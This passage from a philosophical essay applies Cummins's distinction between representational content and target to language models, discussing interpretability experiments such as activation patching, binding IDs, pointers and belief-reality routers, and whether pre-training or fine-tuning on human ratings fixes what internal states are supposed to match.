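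But the pellet is an unclear case, and a theory of error should help with such cases. If the target is food, a frog that can't distinguish pellets from flies is making what Cummins calls a forced error, because its way of representing things is inadequate. Nothing is wrong with the frog or its way of representing things if the target is specks. A scientist who wanted to know whether the frog had misrepresented the pellet would have to choose between these two targets.

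Indeterminate targets also make the content of applications indeterminate, because that content depends partly on the target. If the frog's target is indeterminate between food and specks, it is also indeterminate whether the frog takes there to be food or a speck on its left. This matters little for frogs, which may not have beliefs at all, but the same problem would be much more serious if it affected people.

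Bergman argues that the indeterminacy he accepts need not extend to human beliefs and desires. Cummins would need a similar argument about targets, and the way people correct themselves may provide one. A birdwatcher who takes a wooden decoy for a duck will change her mind when she sees that it is made of wood, which suggests that she was trying to identify ducks, not duck-shaped things. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets however hungry it gets gives us no comparable reason to think that its target is food.

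## Where in a trained network could content and target be told apart?

A trained network has no named variables like CURRENT_POSITION, so something else would have to determine a state's role. To tell content and target apart, researchers would need to be able to move a state and change its role by doing so, just as storing a matrix under another name changes the matrix's role in the chess program.

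### Candidates for a variable

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to the numbers in each list. Part of what it adds comes from attention heads, small components that copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. So the activations form a grid, with the tokens along one side and the layers along the other.

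A token's position is the nearest thing in this grid to an address in memory, but it has no fixed role across texts, because the fifth token may be "drawer" in one text and "the" in another. A layer's role is more stable because its weights stay the same from text to text. However, each layer processes every token, so the layer alone can't separate information about Anna from information about Bob.

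Another candidate is a subspace, a small set of directions within the space of possible activations. We can examine one subspace and ignore the rest. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", for which a model may need to store both that a boat floats and that the word starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". The paper finds that arithmetic on meanings, such as getting from "king" to "queen" using "man" and "woman", works only in a subspace that leaves out facts about spelling.

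The last candidate is whatever reads the activation. An attention head compares a "query" from a later token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys match best. Different heads can process the same text differently. In Pythia-1B, a small model, *Mechanist* (2026) identifies one head that handles beliefs the text attributes to a character, and three others that handle what the paper calls personal belief.

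None of these is an intender by itself. Neither is the memory location in the chess program, since other routines have to read the current position from it. The most plausible counterpart in a transformer is a subspace together with the heads that read it.

On a structural theory, content would lie in the geometry of the activations. Williams describes a study of three language models in which the activations for colour words had roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves. The match was modest but statistically significant. A structural theorist could use this pattern to explain why an activation represents violet rather than olive, but something else would determine whether it represents a cup or a car as violet.

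Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that keeps some of these parts separate. Let *w* be the state of the world, *α*(*w*) the input that the network receives, and *f*₁ the computation up to some chosen layer. The network contains a model of the world at that layer if

*g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*),

where *g* and *φ* are both suitably simple functions. In their example, a network controls a robot vacuum cleaner, *φ* gives the robot's position on a floor plan of the real room, and *g* reads a position off the activations. The network also uses the model if its output depends on the activations by way of *g*.

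The equation has the same form as the earlier condition that what a vehicle shows should equal what it is supposed to show. Here *g* is the mapping rule and *φ*(*w*) could be the target. On this reading, which Li and colleagues do not offer, the network makes an error when the two sides differ. But researchers choose *φ*, so they can use the definition to look for content only after deciding what the activation should match.

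### Copying an activation

Suppose a model reads two short texts:

- Text A: The key is in the drawer. Anna thinks the key is in the vase.
- Text B: The key is in the basket. Anna thinks the key is in the box.

We run the model on Text B and record its activation at the word "basket". Then we run it on Text A, replace the activation at "vase" with the recorded one, and ask the model where Anna thinks the key is and where the key really is. Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention.

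| Hypothesis | Where does Anna think the key is? | Where is the key really? |
|---|---|---|
| The activation carries only a container, and its new place makes it Anna's belief | Basket | Drawer |
| The activation also carries the information that it concerns the real location | No clear answer | Drawer or basket |
| The model doesn't use this activation | Vase | Drawer |

On the first hypothesis, the network is like the chess program. The state has the same content in both texts, but its target is the key's real location in Text B and Anna's belief in Text A. On the second hypothesis, the state keeps its old target. A probe could not distinguish the two hypotheses, since it might decode "basket" from the activation in either case.

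### Tags that link names to values

The first experiments on this question used simpler texts, with no false beliefs. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) mostly reports experiments on the language model LLaMA-30b. A typical text said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. The model had to say which city one of them lives in.

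They first replaced the activation at "France" with one from the same position in another text. The model then placed Alice in the capital of the country named there and still placed Bob in Bangkok. This shows that the activation encodes the country, but not what assigns the country to Alice, because the new activation also came from the first person's country in its text.

Next, they changed the numbers that encode each token's position, as if the activations for the two countries had swapped positions. If position alone determined which country went with which person, the model should have swapped Alice's and Bob's cities, but its answers hardly changed. For whole activations, this result fits the second row of the table better than the first.

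Feng and Steinhardt then found a way to split the activation. They proposed that it is a sum,

*v* = *a* + *b*ₖ,

in which *a* depends on the country and *b*ₖ depends only on whether the country belongs to the first pair or the second. They call *b*ₖ a binding ID. The activation for each name contains a similar tag, and the model answers a question by finding the country whose tag goes with the name's. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, and used it to exchange the tags while leaving the countries alone.

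Before the exchange, the model answered 99 per cent of questions about the first person correctly and all of those about the second. These figures include a correction for the model's general preference for some answers. Exchanging the countries' tags reduced the two scores to 0 and 3 per cent, and exchanging the names' tags instead reduced them to 0 and 1 per cent. Exchanging both brought the scores back to 97 and 99 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

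The tags work like pairs of cloakroom tickets, which match a coat to its owner without describing either. The attendant could renumber every pair and still return each coat to the right person. Similarly, a tag has its effect only because later components compare it with another tag. This fits Cummins's claim about the Eiffel Tower that a vehicle can't set its own target by naming it.

In Cummins's terms, *a* is the vehicle with the content "France", and the matching tags bind it to its target, the country whose capital Alice lives in. Feng and Steinhardt discuss only entities, attributes and binding, so the comparison with Cummins is an interpretation of their results. On this interpretation, we should count only part of the activation as the vehicle, because the whole activation encodes both the country and the tag, and we can distinguish content from target only by separating those parts.

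The tags are fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts with three pairs with ones from other tasks. The model still answered 71 to 87 per cent of questions correctly with tags from three of those tasks, but only 47 per cent with tags from a fourth, whose attributes were several tokens long. Guessing would give 33 per cent. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. Such vectors might carry information about particular names. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test that guards against this by estimating the tags from half of the names and trying them on the other half.

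A state can also help link a name with a value without carrying the value. Information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Alice" can't contain "France", which comes later in the sentence. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that this activation can still serve as an address that a later state associates with the value. A probe that fails to find France at "Alice" therefore doesn't show that the activation is irrelevant.

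### Pointers

We can also ask where the key really is in Text B, record the activation at the last token before the answer, and use it to replace the corresponding activation when we ask about Anna in Text A. If the copied activation already contains the answer, the model should say "basket". If it contains only an instruction to look up the real location, the model should say "drawer", which is where the key is in Text A.

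Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model is given a story in which two characters in a restaurant each fill a container and can't see what the other is doing. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee".

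In the second text, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token before the answer from this text into the first one, and repeated this at each layer for 80 pairs of texts. When they copied it after layer 56, the model always answered "tea", so the activation already carried the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions.

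This is because the state in these layers carries something like "the drink that came first", not yet the drink itself. The first drink is tea in the second text but Bob's beer in the first. Prakash and colleagues call the state a pointer. They call the later step, in which attention heads use the pointer to fetch the drink, a lookback. They found similar mechanisms in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

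The result also shows why the variable can't be a position or a layer. The same token carries a pointer in one group of layers and represents a drink in another, and each layer processes all the tokens at once.

The question was still what Carla believes her cup contains, which is a reason not to identify the pointer with the target. If what she believes it contains is the target of the final state, copying the pointer produced an error by fetching the wrong drink. In the chess program, the equivalent would be a routine that needs the current position but looks up POSITION_AFTER_M. The pointer may also be a vehicle itself, one that represents an item's place in a list and can misrepresent it. Cummins's theory allows this, since the target of POSITION_AFTER_M already depends on what the program has stored in the variable for M.

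"The drink that came first" is too simple a description of what pointers carry. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used longer lists and paired texts so that different kinds of pointer would lead to different answers. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the model's state at the end of the second text into its run on the first, just before it fetches its answer.

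If the state carries the position, "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name, "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it points directly at the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three signals in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In one model with lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer at the start and end of the list but explained only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. A formula combining the three signals gave predictions with a similarity of 0.95 to this model's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

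The third kind of pointer is easy to confuse with the answer itself. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the first. When they copied the state from the second text to the first at the layer just before the answer is fetched, the model did not output "cod". When they copied it at the next layer, the model did. So the earlier state pointed to a word without yet containing it.

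In an ordinary text, the three signals agree. The second pair is also the pair with Ann in it, and the word that goes with Ann is "pie". The signals disagree only when someone has edited the activations, much as the dark specks a frog sees are food except when a pellet drifts past. An experimenter can show that a state carries several signals without showing which of them it is supposed to carry.

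### What Anna believes and what is true

The closest tests of the example with the key are in Steele, Wen and Han's *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). In one of their texts, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is really red. They searched models from three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2) for a small subspace whose contents, when copied from one text to another, best change the model's answer.

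They report two kinds of subspace, one of which, the "value slot", carries a colour. A slot they found using only questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 89 to 95 per cent of its usual effect. So the slot seems to carry a colour but not the information that the colour is what someone believes.

The other kind, which they call a router, is located at the question. Copying a router's contents from one text to another can make the model answer a question about Anna's belief with the real colour, or a question about the real colour with the one Anna believes. The model takes this answer from the text it is reading, never from the text that supplied the copy, so the router seems to select a colour without carrying one. The directions of the belief and reality routers are almost perpendicular.

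This is the pattern in the first row of the table, except that it holds for a subspace rather than the whole activation. The activation in that subspace can mean "blue" whether it represents a belief or a fact, and something else determines which. Steele and colleagues don't discuss Cummins or take a position on whether the model has beliefs.

The same slot can also get its colour in different ways. Some texts require the model to infer what Anna believes, because she saw Ben paint the cup blue but didn't see anyone repaint it red, while others don't require this inference. In the models without instruction training, a subspace found with one kind of text had 74 to 97 per cent as much effect on answers about the other kind as on answers about its own. Cummins's theory allows for this, since what a matrix represents doesn't depend on which routine filled in its cells.

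Steele and colleagues used only a few sentence patterns, however, and they warn that a subspace found by this kind of search may not be one the model uses. To guard against this, they compared each subspace with random ones and checked whether it worked on questions not used in the search. The timing of the copying also matters. They locate the slot at the word that gives the colour, but they describe a typical swap as happening "at the moment of answering". If the answer is already settled by then, the copied state may simply represent the word the model is about to produce. Copying it would then change answers about belief and reality equally, and we would learn little about how the model stores either.

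A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), applies the method to other contexts, such as the colour of a cup in a painting, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. A router found with one of these contexts also worked for the others, with an average transfer of 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families. This suggests a general mechanism that the text can direct to many targets, just as a few intenders in the chess program can have a new target for every line of play.

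Other evidence suggests that content and target are not always so separate. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models have one set of directions for the traits of the person a text is currently describing and another for the traits of the previous person. The two sets are largely perpendicular, so the vector for "the current person has trait X" doesn't resemble the one for "the previous person has trait X". Copying a trait from one set to the other should therefore fail unless it is first translated.

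Cummins could reply that different vectors can have the same content. If the traits are arranged the same way in both sets of directions, the sets share a structure, like two copies of a map on different kinds of paper. To test this, researchers would have to compare the distances and angles among the traits in one set with those in the other. Copying experiments with a handful of colours or drinks don't make this comparison. They can show that a vector makes the model say "blue", but not that it represents blue because of its relations to the vectors for other colours.

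### A vector that turns countries into capitals

In the cases so far, the answer was in the text. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied facts that a model has to recall from its training. They asked GPT-2 Medium, a small and already old model, for the capital of Poland. Around layer 19, its most likely next word changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, caused this change by adding a vector to the activation.

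They then replaced the feed-forward output in six layers with this vector while the model read a meaningless text, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The next word in the pattern is "China", and nothing in the text mentions capitals. With the vector in place, the model's most likely next word became "Beijing".

This didn't always work. Across 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the right capital from about tenth to about third in the model's ranking on average, and to first in 21.3 per cent of cases. It had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, when the model usually continued with the country instead. For American states, this happened in about 20 per cent of cases. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned a strong link between some countries and their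 capitals, perhaps because its training texts seldom mentioned them. The way the model splits names into tokens caused other failures.

Merullo and colleagues describe the vector as applying a function. This seems safer than saying that it sets a target, the capital of whichever country the activation represents, without supplying the content. On the target reading, Vienna would be an error because the target was Yerevan. But nobody asked the model for a capital in the meaningless text, so it is unclear why the model should have named one. The failures are also hard to interpret, because when the vector changes nothing, either it did not set a target or the model had no capital to supply.

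The experiment also bears on whether the vehicles are activations or weights. Merullo and colleagues could remove many of the feed-forward parts with comparatively little harm when the answer was in the text, but not when the model had to recall it. A model's information about Warsaw is therefore at least partly in its weights, whereas the link between Carla and coffee exists only in the activations for one text.

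Activations fit Cummins's account better than weights do. They change from one text to the next, and an experimenter can copy them from one place to another. The weights that link Poland to Warsaw cannot be used to describe something else. One could call these weights vehicles with a permanent target. Or one could say that they are part of the machinery that produces vehicles, so that nothing represents Warsaw as the capital of Poland until the model processes a text about Poland. If the model's weights link Armenia to Vienna, then on the first view the model already misrepresents Armenia, but on the second it makes no error until it processes a text about Armenia.

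### Several readers

A copied vector may work in two places because the same components read it in both. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues find that a few late-layer heads pass the selected colour to the output. If these heads turn the state for blue into the word "blue" whether the question is about Anna or the cup, Millikan could say that the state represents blue because of how those heads read it. She already accepts that a vehicle with a fixed mapping rule can have different targets on different occasions.

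The copying experiments therefore support the weak claim that content and target can differ, but not Cummins's strong claim that use plays no part in fixing content. To test the strong claim, we would keep the vehicle the same and change how the system reads it. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a case like Cummins's traveller with the upside-down map. Someone who navigates Toronto with the compass rose pointing the wrong way reliably gets lost, but Yetman thinks it is obviously false that they no longer have a map of the city.

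We could try something similar with a network by retraining only the late heads, so that they turn the state for blue into "red" and the state for red into "blue". Cummins would say that the states still represent the same colours and the heads now misread them. A use theorist could say that the states have exchanged their contents, or will once the new reading is established. Both views predict the same outputs, so the experiment would not decide between them.

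Another problem is that several components may read the same state. Suppose three components read the activation at "vase" in Text A. One answers questions about what Anna thinks, another predicts where she will look, and the third uses her opinion as evidence of where the key is. The state is correct for the first two but an error for the third, because the key is in the drawer. Cummins can accept this, since he holds that only applications are correct or in error, and the state has three applications. But someone who finds "vase" in the activations can't tell whether the network has made a mistake without also finding out what reads the state.

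*Mechanist* gives the example of a model that reads that James believes a final is in Los Angeles. The model may wrongly answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, or give its own answer, New Jersey, when asked what James believes. "Los Angeles" correctly represents James's belief, so the fault may lie entirely in which component read it, or for what purpose.

Two parts of a network that seem to read the same state sometimes read different ones. The companion paper by Steele and colleagues includes a task in which a rule assigns objects to people by colour. They found that the colour the model reports and the colour it uses to apply the rule depend on different subspaces. Intervening on the second subspace can change who gets a cup without changing the colour the model reports for it. Each subspace could then have its own content and target, and the model could be right about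 the colour in one and wrong in the other.

Most of this evidence comes from texts in which nothing changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of the mechanisms in ordinary language models looked at fixed facts, such as which box an apple is in. But CURRENT_POSITION needs a new value after every move, and a transformer can't overwrite its activation at an earlier token. Suppose a text says that the key is in the drawer and then that Anna moved it to the box. The activation at "drawer" stays the same, so the model has to record the change at a later token or work it out when asked where the key is. Either way, the activation at "drawer" still shows where the key was at first, but not where it is now.

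Whether the old state is now an error depends on what it is for, and we can't learn that from copying. The same is true of the router. When an experimenter changes it and the model answers a question about Anna with the real colour of the cup, we could say either that the model's target is now reality, which it represents correctly, or that its target is still Anna's belief and it has fetched the wrong colour. The activations and the output are the same under both descriptions.

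## What fixes the target of a network's internal state?

In the chess program, the programmer's purpose would settle which description of the router experiment is right, but nobody decided what a trained network's states are for. Several philosophers instead look for the network's targets in how people trained it.

### Williams's argument from training history

Developers train most chatbots in at least two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning on human ratings, reviewers see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

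Williams thinks that the two stages give a model different tasks. He wants to know which structural correspondences a language model exploits, and on the accounts he considers, a correspondence counts only if it helps to explain the system's success. So he needs to say what success is. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can describe a language model as answering questions or as predicting which token is most likely to come next.
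2. These descriptions set different standards. An answer succeeds if it fits the facts, and a prediction succeeds if it fits what people write.
3. To choose between them, we can ask which outcomes created or reinforced the model's present dispositions, as Shea does for animals.
4. Pre-training adjusts the weights according to the gap between the predicted token and the one that came next. It makes no difference whether the text was true.
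5. Human reviewers prefer some answers because they are helpful or honest, so in fine-tuning the meaning and truth of an answer help to cause the adjustment.
6. A model that has had only pre-training therefore has the task of producing probable text, while a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving apt and true answers.

According to step 4, true sentences are often probable, at least in a large and careful collection of text. But if the most probable completion of a sentence is false, pre-training does not discourage it, whereas a reviewer who notices that it is false will mark it down.

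Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) had already argued in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that fine-tuning on human ratings can connect a model's internal states to the world. Søgaard (2025) sorts the main positions on whether such systems understand meaning in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, and he likewise separates language models from chatbots trained on feedback.

### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams illustrates the difference with an imaginary case in which Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The model hasn't been retrained, so it still answers "Warsaw", as most people would for the short time until the news spreads. During that time, the model fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

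The same reasoning applies to a single internal state. Just before the model answers, it has an activation that later layers turn into the word "Warsaw". Suppose the content of this state is Warsaw. Whether the state is an error then depends on its target, and there are more candidates for the target than the two Williams compares. The table follows the state as the news spreads, first to the reviewers and then to everyone else.

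| Target | Few people have heard | Reviewers have heard, most writers haven't | Everyone has heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual capital | Error | Error | Error |
| The city people most often name | Correct | Correct | Error |
| The answer reviewers prefer | Correct | Error | Error |
| The capital when the training text was written | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The weights, the activation and the output are the same in every cell, so a probe that decodes "Warsaw" from the activation would give us no reason to prefer one row to another.

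All the text in pre-training existed before the model read it, so the model never gained anything by matching later events. Perhaps its internal state is only supposed to represent the world as it was when the text was written. We would call an old atlas out of date, but we might hesitate to say that its printer had made a mistake.

On the other hand, a rat also learned its maze in the past, and we don't usually say that its map is supposed to show the maze as it was last week. The map helped the rat because the rat used it to act at the time, which is some reason to think that the map's target is the maze as it is now. Pre-training offers no such reason, but in fine-tuning, reviewers judge answers to questions asked in the present tense, which counts somewhat in favour of the first row.

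### From the task of the network to the target of one state

Even if we agree on the whole network's task, we still don't know the target of any particular state inside it. The chess program's task is to win, but CURRENT_POSITION is supposed to match the board, even when the program is losing.

Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, in *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, describe a simple network in which the target of an internal signal also differs from the task of the whole network. Ferrée and Lockery simulated a worm that has to find the place where a chemical is most concentrated. The worm's one sensor registers the concentration at its current location, but not which direction to take. Ferrée and Lockery steered the worm with a network of five neurons, whose connections they adjusted to get the best score for moving to higher concentrations. Their mathematical analysis of the resulting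 network showed that the worm's rate of turning depended partly on how fast the concentration was changing. The score did not specify what any neuron should register, but a worm with one sensor has to compare the present concentration with an earlier one. It is therefore natural to say that some signal in the network is supposed to match the change in concentration, while the task of the whole network is to reach the peak.

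The training of a language model also affects its parts only indirectly. Suppose that one part of the network has a weight *θ* and produces an activation *h*. Later layers use *h* to compute an output *y*, and training moves *θ* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*. If we treat each quantity as a single number and consider only this one path through the network, the chain rule gives

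∂*L*/∂*θ* = (∂*L*/∂*y*) × (∂*y*/∂*h*) × (∂*h*/∂*θ*).

The factors measure how the loss depends on the output, how the output depends on the activation *h*, and how *h* depends on the weight. None of them measures how well *h* matches anything in the world. If *h* has no effect on later layers, the middle factor is zero and the weight doesn't change. So the gradient indicates whether a slightly different *h* would have lowered the loss, given the state of the rest of the network at the time, but it doesn't specify what *h* is supposed to match.

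A small example shows what this means for Warsaw. Let the model give "Warsaw" the probability *p* and "Kraków" the probability 1 − *p*, where *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*h*)), so that a higher *h* makes "Warsaw" more likely. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the training texts continue with "Warsaw" and the rest with "Kraków". The average loss is

*L* = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

and its derivative with respect to *h* is *p* − *q*. Training therefore pushes *h* down when *p* is greater than *q*, pushes it up when *p* is smaller, and stops pushing when they are equal. If 95 per cent of the texts say "Warsaw", the model ends up giving it a probability of 0.95, wherever the Polish government sits. This is step 4 of Williams's argument in miniature.

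The result is different if the texts contain clues about who wrote them. Canberra is the capital of Australia, but many people think it is Sydney. Imagine that geographers always write "Canberra", tourists always write "Sydney", and the opening of each text shows which kind of writer it is. A network could predict both by keeping one state *h* for the capital, another state *t* for the best-known city, and a switch *g* that equals 1 for geographers and 0 for tourists. Its answer would depend on

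*s* = *g* × *h* + (1 − *g*) × *t*.

The derivative of *s* with respect to *h* is *g*. When a tourist is writing, *g* is zero, so training on the text has no effect on *h*. When a geographer is writing, the loss goes up if *h* carries the wrong city. So only texts in which the writer gets the capital right shape *h*. The whole network is trained to predict what people write, true or false, but *h* lowers the loss by matching the actual capital.

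In this network, an output can succeed while a state is in error. If *h* carried "Sydney" while the network was processing a tourist's text, the prediction would still be right because the network wouldn't be using *h*. An output can also be false although no state has missed its target, as when the network correctly predicts that a tourist will write "Sydney".

Williams has a similar mechanism in mind when he says that a model might start with the real capital and then move away from it to imitate someone who is bad at geography. He adds that a model could instead learn directly which words go together in which kinds of text, without any state that serves to match the facts. We can't tell which mechanism a network uses just by knowing the task of the whole network.

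Even if we found the state *h*, the gradient would not fully determine its target. Australia's actual capital and the city that geographers name as the capital were the same in every training text, so each adjustment to the weights would have been the same under either description. The reason to prefer the actual capital would be that the geographers wrote "Canberra" because it is the capital, and their texts then shaped the weights. A theory of functions has to specify which link in this causal chain is the target, much as it has to specify whether the frog's target is food or dark specks. If Australia moved its capital overnight, the geographers would be wrong until they heard the news. In the meantime, whether *h* was in error would depend on which of the two was its target.

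Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident that training can supply functions. They propose that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss, just as the function of a biological trait depends on its role in survival. They note that mutations are random while training changes the weights in the direction of lower loss, but they think this difference does not matter to the theory. They also argue that representing the world could be an efficient way to make predictions. For example, a model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook would do better if it had some grasp of physics.

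Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim only tentatively for pre-training, and find it most plausible in closed domains such as board games. The usual example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained in 2022 on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and changing the activations changed the model's next moves as one would expect. The researchers also tried leaving out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model did just as well on those games.

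The loss measured only the predicted moves, so Othello-GPT is a good example of a network whose internal state helps by matching something the loss doesn't measure. It is less useful for deciding whether the target is the facts or the words, because a list of moves completely determines the board. Unlike Poland's capital, the board can't change while the text stays the same. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are in effect a language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not.

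### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't connect its words to the world. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and write to each other by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus finds the underwater cable and listens in. It doesn't know English and can't see the islands, but it is good at detecting patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

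Its replies are much like B's. But Bender and Koller think that when A mentions coconuts, the octopus cannot connect the signal with coconuts. They also think that if A invents a catapult and writes about it, the octopus won't know what it is or how it works. Bender and Koller were asking whether such a system understands language, but Williams points out that the same worry applies to what it can represent. If the octopus can't represent coconuts, a text-only model presumably can't represent the capital of Poland either, and the actual capital would be removed from the table.

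Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that two conditions are enough for a state to represent something in the world. The state has to carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and training or evolution must have favoured the state because it carries that information. Text meets the first condition because the people who write it interact with the world. We also rely on such chains when we learn about quarks or ancient cities from books and instruments, although they grant that a language model differs substantially from animals in depending on them completely. Williams doubts that the chains are very reliable, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut", for example, is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby.

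Goldstein and Levinstein add that a thing need not cause the state that represents it. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm, for example, because a drop in air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what causes the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. But they don't claim that the octopus would then represent the catapult. They find it unclear whether any of its internal states match the catapult's structure or have been selected for tracking it.

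These replies are mainly about whether the octopus can have a state that is about coconuts, which is a separate question from what that state's target is. Suppose A asks where the coconuts are on B's island. They are on the south beach, but B misremembers and would have answered "the north beach". The octopus predicts this and sends "the north beach". The message is correct if it is supposed to match what B would have said, but an error if it is supposed to say where the coconuts are. This is true however much the octopus knows about coconuts. So a philosopher could accept every reply to Bender and Koller and still think the outputs of a pre-trained model are only supposed to match text.

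Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the argument applies only to text-only models, and many models now process images. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that images help by themselves, because a model that takes in pixels still needs a history in which its success depended on more than patterns of pixels. They are more optimistic about recent models that control robots, which learn from combinations of images, language and movements. Some states in these models may persist because they help the robot act successfully. But where the training consists of imitating recorded movements, the loss compares a predicted movement with a recorded one, just as pre-training compares a predicted word with a written one. For a cup to make a difference to the training, the loss would have to depend on whether the robot picked it up.

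### What reviewers and automatic checks reward

Reviewers can prefer true answers only as far as they can tell which answers are true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a similar point against the view that fine-tuning connects models to the world. It concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs.

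Suppose most reviewers think Sydney is the capital of Australia and mark down the answer "Canberra", so the fine-tuned model learns to say "Sydney". The training worked if the model's target is what people believe, but it taught the model a mistake if the target is the actual capital.

Williams could say that the general disposition to answer factual questions came from training on thousands of other questions, and that the reviewers were right about most of them. Their beliefs about those questions depended on the facts, so the facts help to explain why the training favoured that disposition. By this general standard, "Sydney" is an error. But the facts explain only most of the adjustments made in training, whereas the reviewers' beliefs explain all of them, including the one for Australia.

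The problem is easier to solve for the frog, because snapping at pellets never fed its ancestors. Fine-tuning has no equivalent of nourishment, since a high rating for a false answer such as "Sydney" changes the weights in exactly the same way as a high rating for a true one.

One could also defend the actual capital as the target by appealing to the reviewers' job. If the developers told reviewers to prefer honest and accurate answers, a reviewer who rewards "Sydney" has done the job incorrectly, and the model has learned the reviewer's mistake. This seems right, but it bases the standard on what the developers wanted, not on what the training reinforced.

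*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects more broadly that people can freely alter both the text and the ratings, so nothing guarantees that a model keeps any representational relation to the world. However, a theory of targets doesn't need such a guarantee. When parents lie to their children about geography, we say that the children are wrong about geography. If we say that dishonest reviewers have made a model wrong about Poland, we are already assuming that its answers are supposed to fit Poland.

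Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program rewards the model if, for example, its solution to an equation matches a stored answer or its code passes a set of tests. No reviewer has to judge each answer, but someone still has to write the check. If the program checks questions about capitals against a list made before Poland changed its capital, it will still reward "Warsaw". The entry in the answer key is therefore another candidate for the table.

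For some problems, the check depends on the thing the answer is about. A program that checks a sum by adding the numbers doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, so unless it has a bug, the rewarded answer is the true one. Code is an intermediate case, because the reward depends on what the code does when the tests run it, but the code may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. In language model training, these checks are the closest equivalent to the frog's nourishment, though they cover a much narrower range of subjects than human ratings do.

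Reinforcement raises a further problem for any account based on training history. In one common method, an answer *a* that earns a reward *R* changes the weight *θ* in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) × ∂log *P*(*a*)/∂*θ*,

where *P*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives this answer and *b* is the average reward for its attempts at the same question. If every attempt is right, *R* equals *b* and nothing changes. So a model that already names the right capital every time when fine-tuning begins gets no reinforcement for doing so.

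If a function requires a history of actual reinforcement, the model's state for Warsaw keeps whatever target it had after pre-training. But if some other adjustment had spoiled the answer, the reward would have fallen on some attempts and training would have pushed the model back towards it. Natural selection maintains many traits in a similar way, by removing the individuals who lack them. Williams looks for the processes that stabilise and maintain a disposition, which suggests that this kind of protection could be enough to give a state its function. In that case, fine-tuning could give a state a new target without changing any of the weights that produce it.

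### Targets without a training history

Some accounts avoid these questions by ignoring how the network came about. Yetman offers sufficient conditions for representation that depend only on what a system can do now. Roughly, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, and doing so enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing. He deliberately doesn't require success, so his lost traveller in Toronto still has a map.

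Yetman's conditions have an advantage if we imagine a language model whose weights came together by chance, like Swampman. Its states could represent capitals at once, whereas Williams's account would deny them targets because the network has no history. Williams's account can handle ordinary language models, since training counts as history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that theories based entirely on evolutionary history have trouble even with these models, which didn't evolve.

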